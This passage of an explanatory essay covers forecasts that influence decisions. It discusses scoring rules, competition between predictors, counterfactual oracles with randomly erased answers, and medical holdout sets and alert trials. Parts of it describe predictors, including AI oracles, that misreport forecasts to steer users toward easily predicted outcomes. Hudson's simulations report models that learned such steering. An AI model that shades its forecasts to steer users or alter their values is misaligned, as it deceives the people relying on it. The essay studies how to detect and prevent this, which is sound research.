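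*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes how this could happen in a hospital. Some patients have a 90% risk of death, which extra care would reduce to 20%. Honest forecasts lead the hospital to give the care, and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the predictor instead reports a 90% risk without the care and a 95% risk with it, the hospital withholds the care and the expected squared error is only 0.09, because the patients' deaths are easier to predict than their recoveries.

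Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem has no general solution for a single predictor. If the user always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that this action really is the best. A natural fix is to give every action some chance, but this isn't enough on its own. Suppose the user follows the better forecast 99% of the time and picks the other plan 1% of the time. The predictor still gains by lying, as the middle column shows:

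| Forecast for plan A | Score if the user always picks the better-looking plan | Score if the user does so 99% of the time | The same, divided by the plan's chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (honest) | −0.250 | −0.249 | −0.438 |
| 20% | −0.188 | −0.189 | −0.528 |

The last column uses a decision scoring rule, which is designed for forecasts that influence a choice. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and others proposed this one in 2011. The program divides each score by the probability that the user would take that action. A rarely chosen action therefore counts for more when the user does take it, which exactly makes up for its rarity. On average, the predictor gets the sum of its expected scores for all the actions, and it can't raise that total by changing which action the user is likely to take. If the user had no chance of taking an action, the program could never score the forecast for that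 action.

Economists have used this idea to design decision markets, where people trade on the results of each possible action and an organization uses the prices to choose. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that traders don't need to know exactly how the organization will choose, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. The organization does need to know the probabilities, and it has to take whichever action is drawn, even one that everyone expects to turn out badly. The scores also become very uneven, because the score for an action with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100 when that action is drawn. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking instead for forecasts of a proxy, which is related to the results but can be observed whatever the organization does.

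It is less clear how often learning systems would exploit the simpler rule. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated markets that always took the action that looked best, and in most runs the programs learned to report roughly as honestly as under a random rule. Some learned to understate certain forecasts, but a later trader with the same information would have had a reason to correct those forecasts.

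A counterfactual oracle with a random draw meets the same requirement as the 2011 rule, but more simply. The oracle is rewarded only when its forecasts are erased. Every action then has the same chance of being chosen, so the scores need no weights. When the forecasts aren't erased, the user can always take the action that looks best. The random draw alone would stop the oracle from steering the choice, even if the user read every forecast. Erasing the forecasts also stops the oracle from being rewarded for influencing the outcome in other ways, such as by alarming lenders.

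Another way to reward a single predictor is to base its reward on how well things turn out for the user, so that both prefer the same action. Hudson objects that this requires the user to write down everything they value, and could reward a powerful AI for changing what the user values or reports. Boeken and colleagues propose instead estimating how unpredictable each outcome was and removing the effect of that unpredictability from the score. The predictor then gains nothing by steering users towards predictable actions, but it also loses nothing by doing so, because nobody checks its forecasts for the actions that users reject. The method also needs at least two observed outcomes for each action it scores, so it wouldn't work for a one-off decision.

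### Making predictors compete

Hudson, the Rubi of the earlier post on oracles, shows that competition between predictors can do what Othman and Sandholm ruled out for one. Each predictor forecasts the result of every action, and its score is

its own accuracy score − the average accuracy score of the others.

The scores always add up to zero. If a predictor steers the user towards an action whose result is easier to predict, its rivals' accuracy improves as much as its own, so it gains nothing.

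In the example with two plans, suppose two predictors both report 20% for plan A, so the user picks B and both score zero. Either can do better by reporting the true 50%, because under Hudson's main rule the user believes the most favourable forecast for each action and so switches to A. The honest predictor's expected accuracy score is then −0.25 and the other's is −0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 and its rival loses the same amount. If one predictor instead exaggerates by claiming that B will succeed 60% of the time, the user picks B, the claim turns out to be far too high, and the honest rival gains.

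Hudson proves that with this rule, whenever no predictor can gain by changing its report, the user takes the best action and every predictor is honest about that action. The predictors have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but only a weak incentive to be accurate about them. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get these incentives by accident.

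Users may not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts. Averaging all the forecasts works with two predictors, but with three or more, one honest predictor may not outweigh the others. An earlier version of the paper, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), solves this by occasionally leaving a randomly chosen predictor out of the average. A user who also wants honest forecasts for actions they may reject can randomize, but only among actions they would be willing to take. Unlike the 2011 rule, this never requires giving a catastrophic action a chance of being chosen.

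The user has to describe the actions in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence what they order, for example by forecasting that they won't enjoy the meal, which leads them to choose something cheap. More detail means many more actions to compare, but the user can compare one half with the other, discard the worse half, and repeat. About ten comparisons narrow 1,000 actions to one.

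Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately rewarded steering by training the predictors to account for how their forecasts would change the user's choice. In one version a model trained alone, in another a model competed against an identical copy of itself, and in a third two slightly different forecasts from the same model competed.

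The model that trained alone became the most accurate about the actions the user chose. Its accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving when it fell. With either kind of competition, both measures of accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it, while competition between identical copies did about as well as removing the reward. Changing the scoring formula, the number of competitors or the user's way of combining forecasts made no major difference. These results show that the incentive works in training, but only in an artificial world with eight possible actions.

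Hudson's proofs also assume that all the predictors have the same information. If one knows more than its rivals, it can gain by steering the user towards the action where its advantage is greatest. Using two copies of one model reduces this risk. Competition doesn't address outsiders' reactions to the published numbers, so these forecasts need the same condition as any other action-conditional forecast.

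Developers could instead try to train a predictor that has no incentive to influence the user's choice. Bengio and colleagues propose training on a fixed collection of data, with no feedback from the effects of the predictor's own answers. They argue that a predictor would need to make many coordinated errors to steer events dangerously, and that this training wouldn't push it toward making them. Hudson is less confident that removing the feedback is enough, because a model trained only on historical data might still start steering events once people act on its forecasts, and so might a model that searches for high-scoring answers. Fixed data also contain little about actions that people have rarely taken. Random trials after erasures could test those actions.

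## Measuring the effect of reading by withholding some answers

Erasing an oracle's answers at random creates a randomized trial of reading them. The questions with erased answers are the control group, and the rest are the treated group. As in a drug trial, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average beforehand, so the difference between their outcomes estimates the effect of reading.

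### Why rare erasure makes the gap hard to measure

The estimator is a simple subtraction:

estimated gap = mean outcome when people read the answer − mean outcome after an erasure.

Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

σ · √(1/n_R + 1/n_E),

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and n_R and n_E are the numbers of read and erased answers. Suppose an oracle answers 10,000 questions, the machine erases 1% of the answers, and σ is 10. The standard error is then 10 × √(1/9,900 + 1/100), or about 1.0. A true gap of 1 would be hard to tell from no gap at all, and even a gap of 2.8 would have only an 80% chance of showing up as statistically significant.

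Nearly all of this error comes from the small control group. If people read a million more answers but the machine erased no additional ones, the standard error would still be about 1.0.

| Chance of erasure | Erased answers out of 10,000 | Standard error | Standard error after subtracting forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
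| 50% | 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column shows the improvement from subtracting each forecast from its outcome, which requires no extra data. The oracle gives each forecast before the draw, so the subtraction doesn't favour either group. If the forecasts account for three-quarters of the variance in outcomes, σ falls from 10 to 5 and the standard error halves.

The published answers alone are enough to estimate the average gap only if the oracle is unbiased. A well-trained counterfactual oracle's error on a published answer comes from the gap and from chance, so its average error on the 9,900 published answers would estimate the average gap with a standard error of only 0.05. But if the forecasts are 1 too low even when nobody reads them, the estimated gap will be 1 too large. Checking for such a bias requires the 100 erased answers, which brings the standard error back to 0.5.

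The number of separate draws also matters, because one draw should cover every question on a topic. If the 10,000 questions fall into 100 topics, a 1% chance of erasure hides one topic on average and has a 37% chance of hiding none. If only one topic is hidden, a bad year for that industry could look like an effect of erasing its forecasts.

The average gap can also be small when the gaps on individual questions are large. Suppose reading the answer raises the outcome by 10 on half of the questions and lowers it by 10 on the other half. The average gap is then zero. No trial can measure the gap on a single question, because people either read the answer or they don't, but the spread of the forecast errors can show that large gaps may exist. With the numbers above, their standard deviation would be 5 after erasures and about 11 when people read the answers, a difference that would be easy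 to detect with 100 erased answers. To learn which questions have positive gaps, you would have to split the data into groups of questions. With five equal groups, each estimate would have a standard error more than twice as large as the overall one.

### Holdout sets for health risk scores

Health services already withhold some predictions, or consider doing so, for a reason similar to the one for erasure. When a risk score works well, doctors give extra care to patients with high scores, and fewer of those patients fall ill. If developers then retrain the score on these patients' records, it underestimates the risk for similar patients, much as the pneumonia records made asthma look protective.

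A holdout set is a group of patients, usually chosen at random, whose doctors don't receive the risk score. Developers retrain the score only on this group. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) take a score to mean the risk under typical care if doctors didn't use the score, which makes it a prediction about a world where the answer goes unread. They add that a random holdout set can also serve as a trial of whether the score helps patients.

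Scotland's emergency-admission score, SPARRA, shows what can happen without a holdout set. Scotland has used versions of the score since 2006 to predict who will need an emergency hospital admission within a year, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained version 4 on records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018. Given a random patient who had an emergency admission or died and a random patient who didn't, version 4 gave the first a higher score 79.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for version 3, with standard errors below 0.05 percentage points. The 50,000 people that version 4 put at highest risk included about 4,000 more who later had an emergency than the 50,000 from version 3.

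But doctors could see version 3's scores throughout those years. If version 3 gave high scores to people with a certain condition, and doctors responded with effective care, the condition would look less dangerous in version 4's training data. The accuracy test used the same records, so it couldn't reveal this error. Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors the higher of the two versions' scores, which slightly reduces accuracy but prevents version 4 from lowering anybody's score. This safeguard is sensible, but it doesn't show how much doctors' use of the score has changed admissions.

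### How many people to hold out

A larger holdout set makes the next version of the score more accurate, but leaves more people without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, write the total cost for a population of N people as

k₁n + k₂(n) · (N − n),

where n is the size of the holdout set, k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score developers trained on n people. As n grows, k₂(n) falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so the total cost has a minimum.

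Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout set has 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about k₂, gives 13,313. The expected number of cases is nearly the same either way, 8,172 or 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters near the minimum. They advise erring on the large side, because the expected number of cases can rise faster when the set is too small. They didn't have the score's original data and estimated k₂ from artificial data that resembled it.

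If the score's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best size for the holdout set grows with the square root of the population size N. A population four times as large needs a holdout set twice as large, so the share of people who go without a score halves.

A trial of 10,271 women would also be fairly precise. About 2% of the women develop pre-eclampsia, so the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 0.14 percentage points. The trial could probably detect a benefit if the score prevented a fifth of cases, but not if it prevented a twentieth.

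Developers can't replace a holdout set with patients whose doctors saw a score and decided against treatment, because those doctors may have noticed signs of good health that aren't in the records. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also argue that records of treatment are rarely enough, since nobody can say how much a doctor's decision depended on the score.

### A trial with silent alerts

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, ran a trial that withheld some alerts from doctors. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss. In six American hospitals, a computer detected it in 6,030 adults and showed a pop-up alert to the doctors of a randomly selected group. For the other patients, it recorded a "silent" alert that no doctor saw. The alert reported a current condition rather than a forecast, but the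 comparison is the same as with erasure.

The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days.

| Hospitals | Patients | Outcome with alert | Outcome with silent alert | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six | 6,030 | 21.3% | 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 20.9% | 21.6% | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) |
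| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 24.3% | 16.3% | 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98) |

Alerts appeared to do harm in the two non-teaching hospitals, where 15.6% of patients died with an alert and 8.6% without one, but the overall average hid this. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, so they treat the finding as a hypothesis. They checked whether extra fluids, drugs or too many other alerts could explain the deaths, and none did. The death rate in these two hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, so it is less likely that the control group was just unusually lucky.

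If the hospitals had withheld only 1% of the alerts, the control group would have had about 60 patients, including eight at the non-teaching hospitals. The standard error of the overall difference would have been about five percentage points instead of one, and the extra deaths would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

The same doctors treated patients in both groups, so they could have learned from the alerts to spot kidney injury in patients with silent alerts too. This would make the measured effect too small. Wilson and colleagues enlarged the trial by 20% to make small effects easier to detect, although extra patients don't remove the bias. They found no sign that the effect changed over time. An oracle's users could learn the same way. An owner who has read 50 forecasts about similar companies can probably guess the 51st when the machine hides it.

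Most other trials also suggest that these alerts change care more than outcomes. According to the review *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, an earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania, with 1,201 patients in the alert group and 1,192 in the control group, found no average benefit. A later analysis of its data identified patients who might benefit, including older people and women. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined an alert with recommended treatments for 2,208 patients, which changed their care but didn't improve outcomes. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found less worsening of kidney injury with alerts, but no reduction in deaths.

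More specific alerts may work better. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, describes a trial of more than 5,000 patients in which doctors received alerts about drugs that might be damaging the kidneys. Doctors stopped more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients did better.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department calculated a risk score for every public school pupil in grades 6 to 9, to warn schools about those likely to drop out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record how the schools responded. Since every pupil had a score, there was no control group.

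In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied a system that sorted pupils into categories by their risk of dropping out. Instead of withholding predictions, they compared pupils just above and just below a cut-off, who had nearly the same risk but different labels. Using almost a decade of records, they found that the system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

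Accuracy can be a bad sign in a warning system, because warnings that stay accurate after people read them may have changed hardly anyone's outcome. If schools had helped most of the pupils with high scores to graduate, the scores would have turned out much too pessimistic. But accurate warnings could also be self-consistent forecasts with a large effect, like the forecast of 10.5 for company number 20. The only way to distinguish these explanations is to compare the outcomes with those of similar cases where nobody reads the forecast.

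*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence from Faria and colleagues (2017) that school early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. The uncertain Wisconsin result is therefore weak evidence against such warnings in general, especially since the state let schools decide how to respond to them.

### Estimating the response from past answers

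A forecaster who knows how readers respond could adjust the published number to allow for it. This requires an estimate of the response function r(o). Comparing past answers with the outcomes that followed is the obvious way to get one, but the resulting estimate can be badly wrong.

In the 26-company experiment, the fully trained oracle publishes each company's unread profit x, and the company then earns 1.3x. Plotting profit against forecast gives a line with a slope of 1.3, but raising a published forecast by 1 raises the profit by only 0.6. The line is steeper because companies with higher forecasts were more profitable to begin with. A forecaster who mistook this line for r would solve o = 1.3o and publish zero for every company.

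*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that this problem is general. If a fixed rule turns facts about a person into a prediction, the same facts always come with the same prediction, so past data can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the facts, even if somebody recorded every prediction.

Random variation in the published number solves this. If the forecaster adds a small random amount η to each forecast before publishing it, the profit becomes

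0.7x + 0.6(x + η) = 1.3x + 0.6η,

so the relationship between η and profit reveals the true slope of 0.6. The oracle's reward doesn't change, because the forecaster alters only the answers that people read.

Erasure shows that company number 20 makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6, a gap of 1.8. Erasure alone doesn't show what the profit would be if people read a forecast of 7.

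Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also describe two situations where past data are enough without deliberate randomness. In the first, the prediction rule is more complicated than the direct link between the facts and the outcome. For example, if the direct link is a straight line but the prediction includes a squared term, any squared pattern in the outcomes must come from the prediction. In the second, the system reports categories, as in Wisconsin, so a sudden jump in outcomes at a cut-off shows the effect of the label. Both methods assume that the effects of the facts and the prediction on the outcome add together.

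The researchers tested these ideas on American census records with simulated effects of predictions. When the past predictions were a fixed linear function of the facts, including them in the data made a model worse at forecasting what would happen under a new prediction rule. When the researchers added noise or squared terms to the predictions, or rounded them, a model that included the predictions was about as accurate as one trained on outcomes under the new rule.

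These results assume that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anybody else. Investors who read a good forecast for one company may sell shares in another, which breaks this assumption. An estimate from one group of readers may also be wrong for the next group. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with German employment records. If a job centre in Bavaria gives training to people with high predicted risks, the training changes the data the centre would use to learn about jobseekers in the rest of Germany. The paper's guarantee on how well the model will generalize weakens as more people get training because of the predictions.

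### Readers respond to the corrected number too

Even a good estimate of the gap goes out of date once the forecaster uses it, so repeated corrections for company number 20 move the forecast toward the self-consistent value of 10.5.

In medicine, such corrections can make patients worse off. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The patient's doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. If each point on the score lowers the patient's actual risk by two-thirds of a point, a score of 50% reduces the risk to about 17%. If the developers then correct the score to 17%, doctors do less and the risk rises to 39%. After further corrections, the score settles at 30%, which is accurate, but the patient is much more likely to fall ill than with the original, inaccurate score.

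The forecaster could instead publish the predicted profit if nobody reads the forecast and the estimated change if people do as separate numbers. For company number 20, the first report would give a profit of 6 and a change of about 1.8. But investors can add these together. If they treat the sum, 7.8, as the forecast, the change grows to 2.88, and after repeated updates the two numbers approach 6 and 4.5, which again add up to 10.5.

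Separating the numbers therefore doesn't remove the circularity, but it keeps information that the corrected forecast loses. A buyer who doubts that investors' enthusiasm will last can use the 6, while somebody estimating next year's tax revenue can use the total. The machine can also keep using erasure to score the 6, as long as it hides both numbers. The forecaster should say which group of questions the gap comes from and how uncertain the gap is, since an average over many companies may be wrong for this one.

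If doctors read that a patient's risk is 50% but that similar patients' risk has fallen by 33 points after doctors saw the score, they might conclude that most of the danger will pass even if they do nothing. They would also need a warning that the risk fell only because doctors acted on the 50%.

### Is it ethical to withhold a useful answer?

Withholding an answer is easier to justify when the person can manage without it for a while. Chislett and colleagues contrast SPARRA with a score used to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SPARRA predicts admissions over a year, doctors have many other ways to judge a patient's health, and patients in a holdout set can still receive every treatment. The sepsis score updates every 15 minutes, and a missed warning could be fatal. They conclude that a holdout set could be acceptable for SPARRA but would be a gross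 violation of research ethics for sepsis, even with consent.

Asking for volunteers respects people's choices but spoils the comparison, because volunteers differ from other patients and there may be too few of them. Withholding scores from whole hospitals or districts chosen at random gives neighbours the same care, but makes care depend on where people live. Choosing individuals at random without asking them gives the best data, but patients who later find out may lose trust in their doctors.

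Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that not having a holdout set can be unethical, because everybody eventually gets a less accurate score without one, whereas a holdout set limits the loss to a small group. Their theorem supports this for large populations if risks keep changing and the score's benefit depends on its accuracy. The argument doesn't apply if leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable.

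Both sides of this argument assume the prediction helps. In the kidney trial, ethics boards let the researchers proceed without patients' consent because the boards thought the alerts carried minimal risk, and because telling patients about their condition would have spoiled the control group. At the non-teaching hospitals, patients without alerts seem to have fared better. Without a control group, those hospitals might have kept using the alerts and not noticed the deaths.

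In medicine, randomization is easiest to defend when experts are genuinely unsure which option is better. Chislett and colleagues point out that if experts are ever this unsure about a score, it is when the score is new. An oracle's users could therefore erase a large share of its answers to low-stakes questions at first, perhaps half, and reduce the share once they know that reading helps. Changing the share wouldn't change the oracle's best answer. Users would still need to erase some answers later to keep the estimate of the gap up to date, because people who have come to trust the oracle may react to its answers more strongly than they did at first.
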